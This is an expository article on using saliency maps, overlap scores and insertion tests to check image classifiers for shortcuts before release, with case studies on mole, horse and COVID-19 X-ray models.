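Developers should tune cut-offs on different images from the ones that decide the release. Kierdorf and Roscher (2023) did this in *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction*, with a model that predicted from photographs whether a cauliflower would be ready to harvest within three days. They sorted the saliency maps of the validation photographs into eight clusters and chose a rule that reversed the model's answer in any cluster where more than 75% of answers were wrong. Then they applied the same reversals to the test photographs. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 90.3% on the validation photographs and from 72.4% to 88.1% on the test photographs. The test figures are the fairer estimate because the test photographs were not used to choose the rule. However, all the photographs came from one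 field, so even the test figures are weak evidence about other fields.

The developer also needs the chance level. The region's share of the image is only a first estimate, because a method's grid and cut-off can shift the chance level. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, measured it by running random maps through the same scoring code as the real ones. Their models estimate from ultrasound videos what fraction of its blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The random maps' average overlap was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the image.

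A failure rule has a number, a group and a consequence. For the mole classifier, one rule might be to inspect every case if more than 5% of the correct predictions at either clinic have low IoU. Another might be to hold the model back if adding any suspected artefact could turn more than 5% of its "malignant" answers to "benign". Here "could" means that the developer compares the 5% limit with the upper end of the interval rather than with the observed rate, because otherwise a small sample would make the rule easier to pass.

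Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, urge researchers who study explanations to use falsifiable hypotheses and objective measurements. A rule like this one is falsifiable, unlike "the maps should look reasonable". The developer should date the rule and show it to someone else before computing any scores.

### Scoring every image and reading the worst groups

The scores should come from the exact version the developer means to release. A good overlap score for an earlier version is weak evidence about the release version, even if their accuracy is equal. Han and Kim trained one of their models three times, changing only the random seed. The average errors were almost the same (6.82, 6.94 and 6.94 points), but the overlap was 0.465, 0.520 and 0.505. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* also reports that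 both accuracy and IoU varied substantially over five runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

Each image then gets its three scores and one of the eight patterns. This requires defining a correct prediction, which is not obvious when the model outputs a number. For beer ratings, Boggust and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within half a star.

Overall counts can hide poor results in one group, so the developer breaks them down by class, by site and by any subgroup the use description mentions, such as skin tone or type of camera. For one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the marked region for 54.1% of findings at Stanford but only 32.7% at the Vietnamese hospitals. At the NIH, it did so for 48.7% of all findings but 96.4% of enlarged hearts. The heart is a large target, which is one reason to break the results down by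 region size as well.

With enough groups, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 correct predictions into 20 groups of 50, and the true rate of low IoU is 15% in every group. About three times in four, at least one group will still have a measured rate of 24% or more. The developer can start by examining the worst group, but needs fresh images from it before concluding that it is worse than the rest.

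To read the maps, the developer views each image beside its map, preferably with someone who knows the subject, and writes down what the map highlights. The description should be specific enough to count in the training data, such as "blue sticker to the left of the mole" rather than "background". The map should also explain the right class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in models, advise anyone confirming a visible shortcut to use inputs that contain it and to compute the map for the class it is tied to.

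### Turning a suspicion into an insertion test

An insertion test measures how often a suspected shortcut, such as the sticker, changes the model's answer. The developer adds the shortcut to inputs that lack it and counts how many predictions change. A map can show that the sticker is salient, and a count can show that stickers tend to appear with benign moles, but neither shows how often adding a sticker would change a prediction.

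Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define the count precisely and call it the spurious score. Let c be the class associated with the signal. Among inputs that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to c, the score is the share that the model assigns to c once the signal is there:

spurious score = P(prediction with the signal added is c | prediction without it is not c)

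One of their signals was a hospital tag that they pasted onto the hand X-rays of all children in the pre-puberty class. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any signal, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. They chose these thresholds to select clear-cut models for an experiment, and the thresholds would make poor safety limits. A cancer classifier with a score of 0.09 counts as normal, even though adding a sticker to the image would make it miss nearly one in ten of the cancers it would otherwise catch.

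The condition after the bar matters because only lesions that the classifier first called malignant can switch to benign. When Nauta and colleagues pasted coloured patches beside malignant lesions, the share that the classifier called malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, a drop of 69.5 points. The spurious score is therefore 69.5/88.6, or about 0.78. After they retrained the classifier on photographs without patches, the score was still about 0.4. They suspect that patches had become so unfamiliar to the retrained classifier that its answers were unreliable.

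An inserted object also covers part of the image, and that alone might change the model's answer. Nauta and colleagues therefore left out photographs in which a patch overlapped the lesion. They also ran a control in which they replaced each pasted patch with artificial skin. The large drops disappeared, so the patches themselves had caused them.

Insertion tests can also show that a suspected artifact has little effect. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, grouped skin lesion images by their content and saliency maps together. One of the four groups consisted mostly of images with black frames, and another often showed rulers, so they suspected both. They added each to 884 images and, for comparison, did the same with a red circle that never occurs naturally in the archive. With black frames, the number of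 benign lesions that the model called malignant rose from 31 to 228, a spurious score of about 0.23. Rulers moved the predicted probability by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average, about as much as the red circle. Rulers were clearly not the main problem, although they shifted the prediction for individual images by up to 22 points.

The consequences depend on the direction of the change. Black frames pushed this model towards "malignant", which causes false alarms, and the coloured patches pushed Nauta and colleagues' classifier towards missed cancers. A developer might accept a score of 0.05 for the frames but not for the patches.

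Some signals, such as a pacemaker on a chest X-ray, are hard to paste in convincingly. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses an image generator to add or remove a pacemaker while leaving the rest of the X-ray mostly unchanged. A separate classifier, not the one being checked, guides the generator.

A weak intervention can also miss a real dependence. A small, faint sticker may have no effect on a model's prediction even if a larger, clearer one would. Han and Kim ran into this problem when they did the test in reverse, removing a feature instead of adding one. When they replaced the left ventricle with scrambled pixels in the two video frames where experts had traced it, the prediction moved no more than when they scrambled an area of equal size elsewhere. When they did the same in all 32 frames, the prediction moved twice as much as it did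 with the control area.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A developer has a mole classifier for two clinics, an annotated sample of 1,000 photographs and the 5% limit on switches from "malignant" to "benign".

Of the 880 photographs the model gets right, 132 (15%) fall under "sufficient context", meaning that the answer is correct but the salient pixels lie mostly outside the mole. The formula gives an interval of about 12.6% to 17.4%. This percentage measures how often the pattern occurs among correct answers, so it is not an error rate.

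The developer opens the 132 photographs and finds that 120 (91%) show a benign mole with a coloured sticker beside it. Only 80 (11%) of the other 748 photographs the model classified correctly have a sticker. In the training data, stickers appear only with benign moles, so the model may have learned to treat a sticker as a sign that a mole is benign. The developer can't tell from these photographs, because the moles really are benign and a model that judged them by their shape would give the same answers.

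The developer takes 200 malignant photographs that have no sticker and that the model calls malignant, and adds stickers of various sizes and colours without touching the mole. The model now calls 90 of them benign, which gives a spurious score of 0.45, with an interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.52. When the developer uses skin-coloured discs in the same positions instead, the model's answer changes on only 4 photographs, which rules out the covering of skin as the main cause.

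The upper end of the interval is ten times the limit, so under the rule the developer holds the model back. The number of cancers it would have missed because of stickers depends on how often clinics photograph cancers with them. If they do so for one cancer in ten, the model would miss 4.5% of the cancers it would otherwise catch. If they never use stickers, it would miss none for this reason, but its accuracy on benign moles would probably be lower than in the sample, where stickers helped.

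The clinics could instead agree to keep stickers out of the photographs, and the software could reject any photograph that contains one. That would be a restricted release, and the rejection step would need its own test. Or the developer could paint the stickers out of the training photographs and retrain the model. Nauta and colleagues' experience suggests that this may reduce the problem without removing it, so the developer has to repeat the insertion test on photographs that weren't used in the repair. If adding stickers switches the model's prediction on none of 300 new malignant photographs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is within the limit. To meet a limit of 0.5%, the developer would need about 600 photographs with no switches.

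The developer should record the decision in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The record should include the exact model file, the intended use, the source of the sample, who marked the regions, the saliency method and its settings, and the cut-offs with the date the developer fixed them. It should also list the pattern counts for every group and the result of every insertion test, including those that found nothing. It should end with the changes that would require the developer to reconsider the decision, such as a new camera or a third clinic.

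### An insect camera trap

Developers have used the overlap to judge their own models. Wildlife cameras usually rely on a heat sensor to decide when to take a picture, which works badly for small, fast, cold-blooded animals. *Towards Scalable Insect Monitoring* (2024) describes very small neural networks trained to run on the camera and tell images with an insect from images of plain background. Such a network could easily learn which flowers or backdrops tend to have insects on them, so the researchers measured how much of the saliency fell inside boxes around the insects, which is close to SC. They compared networks trained on colour images with networks trained on greyscale ones, and concluded that the networks relied little on spurious background features.

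The team also tested the networks on data from distributions that were not in the training set. AUC was above 87% on this data, compared with 91.8% to 96.4% on validation data. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random image with an insect a higher score than a random image without one, so guessing would get 50%. The good result on new data fits the saliency finding, but measuring saliency overlap could not have replaced this test. A network can base its score on the insect in familiar scenes and still fail to detect one against unfamiliar vegetation, so tests at other sites are still necessary.

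The check also works only on images that contain an insect. An empty image has nothing to draw a box around, so computing GTC would require dividing by zero, and SC is zero whatever the saliency map highlights. Overlap therefore can't show why a camera wastes storage on pictures of moving leaves. The team would need to run insertion tests for those errors, or at least examine the false alarms closely.

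### Judging one's own model

A developer who wants to release a model can unintentionally bias almost every step of the check, most easily the choice of cut-off. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares saliency with experts' marks on two kinds of heart recording. To treat both kinds equally, the researchers tried cut-offs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest overlap. This is sensible for their purpose, but a developer who did the same for a release decision would be reporting the best of about a hundred results. Fixing the cut-off on separate images prevents this, and reporting the scores at a few neighbouring cut-offs shows whether the conclusion depends on the exact value.

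Developers also risk biasing the check if they mark the regions themselves. In *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, the study team outlined the lungs themselves, but lungs have visible borders, which left little room for bias. A mole with a blurred edge leaves more room, especially if the person marking it has already seen where the model's saliency falls. To guard against this, someone outside the team who has seen neither the saliency maps nor the predictions can mark the regions. If the budget won't cover the whole sample, an outsider can re-mark a random tenth of it, and the developer can publish how closely the two sets of marks agree.

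The same study examined its maps by eye on representative cases. Examples can illustrate a finding, but what they show depends on which ones a person picks. A developer who shows maps to a release committee should pick them at random or show the maps for the twenty lowest-scoring images from each class.

Explaining away is harder to guard against. Once a developer has found the stickers, they can always find a reason to call them legitimate context, perhaps that nurses put them beside moles that look harmless. Someone with no stake in the release should sort the worst images into "context that will hold at the clinic" and "context that may not", and every image in the second group should get an insertion test. In the nurses example, that person would ask whether a sticker could ever end up beside a cancer.

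After the third round of retraining and rescoring on the same 1,000 photographs, the developer has in effect tuned the model to them. To keep an unbiased final test, the developer can set aside half of the annotated images before the first round and use them only for the final decision. The early scores will be somewhat less precise because they come from fewer images.

Finally, the developer may start to treat people's confidence in the model as the result of the check. Davis and colleagues traced the habit of judging explanations by the trust they create and found that its advocates wanted others to adopt models they had built. They call optimising for trust a possible form of "metric hacking", since an explanation can raise trust even when the model is no better. The decision to release the model should rest on counts such as the 90 switched photographs, and it should be signed by someone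 whose deadline doesn't depend on the answer.

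## Does the saliency map show what the model uses?

An overlap score measures how closely a saliency map matches a marked region. A release decision depends on what the model used, which the developer sees only through the saliency method, so any fault in the method carries over into the score. For example, suppose the marked region is a mole, and the method always highlights the most prominent object, which is also the mole. A model that relies on the mole and one that relies on a sticker beside it would then get the same high score.

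A saliency map is plausible if it matches what a person would expect, and faithful if it reflects what the model uses. Overlap with an annotation measures plausibility, and it is evidence about the model only if the map is also faithful. If a model relies on stickers, a faithful map will look implausible, which reveals the fault. But an unfaithful map of the same model could look plausible and score high on IoU, GTC and SC.

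### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a saliency method gives it much the same map as a trained network, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

For the first, they took Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, from the output down to the input. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. For the second, they shuffled the training labels of two small image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing.

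Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that keeps only positive gradients on the way back through the network, gave the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by a Grad-CAM map, also gave unchanged maps. On the network trained with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence.

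A bird was still recognisable in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the original and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised if the scores kept their signs. Developers often take absolute values before applying a cut-off, which discards the signs, the part of the map that depended most on training.

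The outline remains because the image itself is a factor in every integrated gradients score. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero. If G is a white digit on a black background, every pixel with a nonzero score lies inside G, so SC is 1.0 whether or not the network has learned anything.

### Why a map can resemble an edge drawing

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no model at all. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation. To see why, the group worked out the gradient for a very small network that slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

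∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ

where l is the network's output, k and m run from −1 to 1, and w holds the nine filter weights. The value of a is 1 where the filter's result is zero or more and 0 where it is negative. In a uniform area all the nearby values of a are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient stands out. None of this depends on the weights having come from training. The group suggested, without proving it, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

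A saliency method that only traces edges could still get a high overlap score, because marked objects tend to have more edges than plain backgrounds. For example, it could score well on a dark mole against smooth skin even if the network were untrained.

### A control with a randomised copy

A developer can measure this effect by repeating the whole check on a copy of the model with random weights, keeping the images, saliency method, settings and cut-off rule the same. The copy's predictions are meaningless, so each map should be computed for the same class as before. Several random copies are better than one. It is also worth repeating the check with only the top layers randomised, because some methods produce maps that don't depend on those layers.

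The following numbers are invented. Both methods explain the same trained model, and a randomly placed map would have an SC of 0.20.

| Method | SC, trained model | SC, randomised copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Method A scores higher than Method B, but its score is nearly as high before training. Method B's score is more informative because it falls almost to chance when the model is untrained. A comparison with random maps, the control in Han and Kim's echocardiogram study, would not have revealed this difference, because random maps contain no information from the image.

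A network trained on shuffled labels is a stricter control, because its weights are trained and only the link between images and labels is missing. However, it requires a full training run.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports an argument by Yona and Greenfeld that a failed test shows the method can produce sensible-looking maps without any learning for this network design and task, but doesn't prove the method insensitive to weights in general. That is a fair objection to banning a method outright, but it matters little to a developer who is asking about this network and these photographs. If the copy scores as well as the trained model, the overlap figure is not evidence of what the model learned.

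Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a saliency map can change completely when the weights change and still misrepresent what the trained model uses.

### Planting a known fault

A more direct test is to build a model with a known fault and see whether the maps reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did this for several kinds of fault. (They also asked 54 people to judge the faulty models.)

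To create a shortcut, they pasted photographs of birds onto a sky and photographs of dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network got 97% right on pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. They then compared maps from 15 saliency methods with two masks. The strict mask gives all the importance to the background. The relaxed mask weights that background by the saliency map of the background without an animal. They scored each comparison by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and was almost exactly zero for a random map.

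With the relaxed mask, similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the group concluded that the maps identified the planted background. With the strict mask, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.08. One was VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image. It had the highest score with the relaxed mask, 0.98. Since the relaxed mask is made from a saliency map, a high score may partly measure consistency between maps. Still, the result is encouraging for the overlap check, because SC measured against the animals should have been low for most methods, which would have been correct. However, the planted shortcut was large, filling everything outside the object.

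Wrong labels were much harder to detect from the maps. The group flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps for the same image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and one with a wrong label. The similarity between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A bird labelled as a dog still gets a map that highlights the bird, so its overlap score would look normal.

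The group also repeated the weight test on VGG-16 with more methods. Guided backpropagation, several forms of relevance propagation and other methods that alter the backward pass gave nearly the same maps after the upper layers' weights were randomized. Those layers turn image features into a decision about the class. A map that doesn't depend on them may show which features the network can detect without showing which ones determined its answer.

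In another test, the group computed maps for clothing images using networks trained for other tasks, such as recognising digits. The plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 with those from the network trained on clothing, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was about 0.001. Someone comparing the two sets of maps by eye could easily take them for explanations of the same decision.

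### What the impossibility results rule out

These experiments test particular methods on particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for all methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values.

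The theorem concerns questions about what would happen if one feature changed a little. For example, would the output change if a watermark pixel became slightly brighter? A user who looks only at the scores has to choose between two answers, such as "no change" and "a steep rise". Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user's rule gets each kind of model right, in the worst case. For any complete and linear method and any rule,

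specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than ignoring the model and tossing a coin.

For example, suppose an image has one pixel with brightness 0.8 and the baseline is 0. Because the pixel is the only feature, a complete method must give it the score f(0.8) − f(0).

- Model A's output rises from 0 to 0.5 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then stays at 0.5. The pixel scores 0.5, although small changes around 0.8 have no effect.
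- Model B's output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.6, then climbs back to 0.5 at 0.8. The pixel scores 0, although the output is changing steeply at that point.

The score depends on the two ends of the path, and the question is about the slope at one of them.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline lies partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A black baseline normally meets the second condition for any pixel that isn't nearly black. The proof also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and the scores do give the right answer for linear models.

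The theorem shows that any rule will fail on some models, but not that ordinary training produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experiments tested individual pixels, which rarely matter much to an image classifier, while an overlap score covers regions of thousands of pixels. The theorem, however, also applies to groups of features.

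It doesn't cover plain gradients, which are correct for a small enough change. The zero gradient on a levelled-off output, which looked like a failure earlier, correctly shows that a small change doesn't matter there, whereas integrated gradients measures something else.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to change the input many times and look at the output. Suppose the output can change by at most L times as much as a feature does. Then n random tries within a distance δ will detect an effect larger than ε with a probability of at least

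1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten features the group puts it at roughly 20,000 tries. An insertion test avoids most of this cost because it asks about one specific change, such as adding a sticker. It also avoids the theorem, since it doesn't use saliency scores to reach its answer.

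### Matching the method to the question

In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust and colleagues argue that a good method doesn't have to pass every test. A complete account of a model would be something like a printout of its weights, which nobody could use. Every saliency method leaves something out, so users should ask whether it leaves out anything they need. They therefore split faithfulness into sensitivity to the input, the class and the model. One developer of saliency methods they interviewed needed the map to respond to changes in the class and the model but not in the input.

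This is a good reply to anyone who wants to discard saliency altogether, but it doesn't make every method suitable for a release check. The developer wants to know whether this trained model would react to a sticker, so the map has to respond to both the model and the input. Guided backpropagation is unsuitable because its map doesn't respond enough to the model.

Chaszczewicz is more pessimistic about matching methods to tasks. Her review of work on images, text and graphs describes a recurring pattern in which researchers introduce a method on simple examples, later tests cast doubt on it, and further tests contradict one another, so nobody can say which method suits which job. A developer can get around part of this problem by training a copy of the model on photographs with a planted sticker, confirming with an insertion test that the copy relies on the sticker, and checking whether SC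 falls. This shows whether the method can produce a low score when it should, which the developer needs to know in addition to whether a high score could be meaningless, as tested with the randomised copy.

### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas, but many current image models are vision transformers. A typical vision transformer cuts a photograph into 196 square patches, turns each into a token (a list of numbers), and passes information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Newer designs restrict or approximate attention to save computation.

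Results for one network design often don't carry over to another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 saliency methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers, using the same 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods on each network by pointing-game hit rate, using boxes around the objects. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two methods designed for transformers, attention rollout and AttnLRP, were defined for only one of the seven transformers.

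Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 98% on the convolutional network and 100% on three of the transformers. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, its hit rate was 55%, below the 61% for a random point. Four other methods scored 90% or more on the same network, so the problem is probably Grad-CAM's map, not the model. A developer who switched to such a network and kept using Grad-CAM would see overlap drop sharply and might blame the new model.

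The three 100% scores also depended on using the object's box. Measuring the share of saliency inside the object's exact outline instead lowered them to 51%, 60% and 55%. A random map would get 18%.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found a fault that measuring overlap can't detect. Relevance propagation starts from the model's score for a class and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, keeping the total the same back to the pixels. When the group applied existing rules to five newer transformers, the total either collapsed to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The maps still located objects well, even though they no longer divided up the prediction. The group's method keeps the total under control, and a developer can check any relevance map by adding up its scores and comparing the sum with the model's score for the class.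 A correct total is only a minimum requirement, since a map that put the whole score on one arbitrary pixel would also have it, so the group also compared its maps with estimated Shapley values.

The usual way to test faithfulness is to remove the parts of the image that a map ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blanks out an image's 196 patches one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse. The score is the difference between the areas under the two prediction curves, so better maps score higher. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38. The gap was much wider on a two-class task, where rollout scored 0.15 and BiCAM 0.46. *DAVE* (2026), which introduces another transformer method, reports the results of a removal test separately from the share of saliency inside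 the bounding box. Developers would benefit from doing the same.

Both papers led by Nishankar found that a related measure, faithfulness correlation, could barely distinguish one method from another. This need not contradict the removal results. In the benchmark, each step of that measure altered 224 of about 50,000 pixels, less than half a percent. A change that small hardly affects a robust transformer's output, whereas blanking every patch in turn eventually does. The researchers limit their conclusion to the settings they used.

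### Removing tokens to find shortcuts

Like the grey squares used in occlusion, blanked patches can themselves change a prediction. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, give examples in which a convolutional network took a partly masked corgi for a doormat. A transformer can accept fewer tokens than usual, so the group deletes a token outright. The influence of token k is

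Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

where ŷ is the model's confidence in the correct class with all the tokens and ŷ₋ₖ its confidence without token k. This takes 197 runs of the model for each photograph. The group then compares influence inside and outside the object's box in two ways. A-TSI divides the average influence outside by the average inside, and M-TSI does the same with the largest single values. A result above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings.

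Deleting tokens identified patches that matter more to the model than those Grad-CAM picked. Masking the 20 most influential tokens lowered a standard transformer's confidence by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM's top 20. The researchers also compared three transformers with the same architecture but different training. On about 26,000 photographs that all three classified correctly, average M-TSI was 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE were first trained without labels. Among the photographs with high scores, the researchers found some in which the influential tokens lay on a watermark. They also found mammograms in which the influence lay outside the breast area, though they show only selected examples.

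M-TSI can exceed 1 by chance, especially when the object is small. If influence is scattered at random and a box covers 40 of the 196 tokens, the largest value will fall outside the box 80% of the time. For a ping-pong ball that fills one token, that rises to more than 99%. For all three models, the classes with the highest M-TSI among correctly classified photographs were space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls. Kang and colleagues list small objects among the causes of high scores, and a developer should compare M-TSI only between objects of similar size. A-TSI doesn't have this bias because it compares averages.

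Deleting one token at a time can also miss a shortcut that spans several tokens. If a watermark covers four patches and any one of them is enough for the model, deleting a single patch won't change its answer.

The researchers also tried replacing token deletion, and separately the boxes, with attention maps, which take less work. Replacing token deletion gave similar scores for DINO, with a correlation of 0.81 for A-TSI on correctly classified photographs, but the correlations for the other two models were only 0.23 and 0.33. To replace the boxes, they treated the tokens with the most attention as the object. With the best choice of how many tokens to include, the correlation with the box-based version was 0.68 to 0.84 for A-TSI and 0.20 to 0.49 for M-TSI.

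Using attention instead of boxes removes the human judgment that the check depends on. If the model attends strongly to a watermark, the check treats the watermark as part of the object and no longer penalizes the model for relying on it. The correlations are decent because models usually attend to the object, but a developer needs to find the photographs where they don't. Kang and colleagues also advise caution here.

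They have not validated either index on models with known shortcuts, but they compared both indices with a test that adds noise to the object or to its surroundings, using 4,375 photographs. The indices and the noise test agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object in 60% to 80% of cases. That agreement is modest, because two unrelated tests that each flagged one photograph in five would agree 68% of the time.

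### Text and long answers

The check works for text if the model assigns a label and people have marked the words that justify it. Chaszczewicz recounts a long argument about using attention weights as the saliency map, which is tempting because the model already computes them. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. They could also move the attention to irrelevant words with almost no change in the output. For the question "Where is Sandra?", one model attended to the garden, where Sandra had gone, but its output barely changed when they shifted its attention to the place where John had gone.

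Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that changing the weights for one example at a time doesn't produce a working model that attends to the wrong words. When they trained such models on whole datasets, the alternative weights differed less from the originals and carried less useful information. Others found that the answer varies with the task. Deleting the marked words and rerunning the model is slower than looking at attention, but it directly tests whether those words matter.

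The overlap check is hard to apply when a language model writes a long answer. Each generated token has its own saliency map, so a 300-token answer to a 2,000-token prompt produces 600,000 scores, and the developer must decide how to combine them. Each token also depends on the text the model has already written. If the model reasons at length before answering, much of the answer's saliency may fall on that reasoning instead of the document in the prompt.

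The larger difficulty is defining the ground truth region. The region is obvious when one sentence of a document answers the question. In a summary, each sentence draws on different passages, and two good summaries may draw on different ones. For advice or an essay, the prompt may contain nothing to mark, because the content comes from what the model learned in training.

When an answer should be based on a document, the developer can split the answer into separate claims and have someone mark the passage that supports each one. Each claim then has a region to compare with the saliency map. Deleting the passage shows whether the model needed it. If the model still makes the same claim, it may be relying on something it learned in training, which an overlap score for the prompt would not reveal.

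## Can the check find a shortcut the developer does not suspect?

An insertion test requires the developer to suspect a shortcut already, because the developer has to choose what to insert. Saliency maps can suggest a candidate by highlighting a feature nobody had thought about, and with some models they have. But the results were less encouraging when researchers planted shortcuts and measured how well the maps revealed them.

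### The source tag on horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises an image by statistics of its small patches. Both recognised horses accurately. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class.

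The heatmap only suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, so the group tested this by editing photographs. Removing the tag from horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". An overlap check would probably have raised the same suspicion, because the tag lies outside any box around the horse, so SC would have been low.

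The group also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to search a whole dataset. It groups similar heatmaps within a class, and it found four strategies behind the "horse" predictions. The model relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and similar context in another, and on the tag in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones.

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so other photographs need padding at the borders. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify aeroplanes. The group had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault. This is the clearest case of saliency exposing an unsuspected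 shortcut, and finding it took a systematic search of the whole dataset.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore predict the label perfectly from any consistent difference between the two sources.

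The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* also reports that the researchers looked for specific shortcuts after seeing this drop. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges and left-right markers.

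To test the markers, the group swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, the group swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only about four raised the odds for the negative X-ray more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds for the positive one more. The group also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they tend to be in positive ones, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These figures come from single images, so they show that markers and positioning can sway the model but not how often they change its answer. Measuring that would require a spurious score over many X-rays.

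In this case, saliency narrowed down a fault that a test on data from new hospitals had already revealed. The suspected shortcuts were also familiar, since an earlier study had found that pneumonia models could learn from text on X-rays. But the test on new hospitals could miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at those hospitals, so a COVID-19 model that used either as a shortcut could keep some of its accuracy there.

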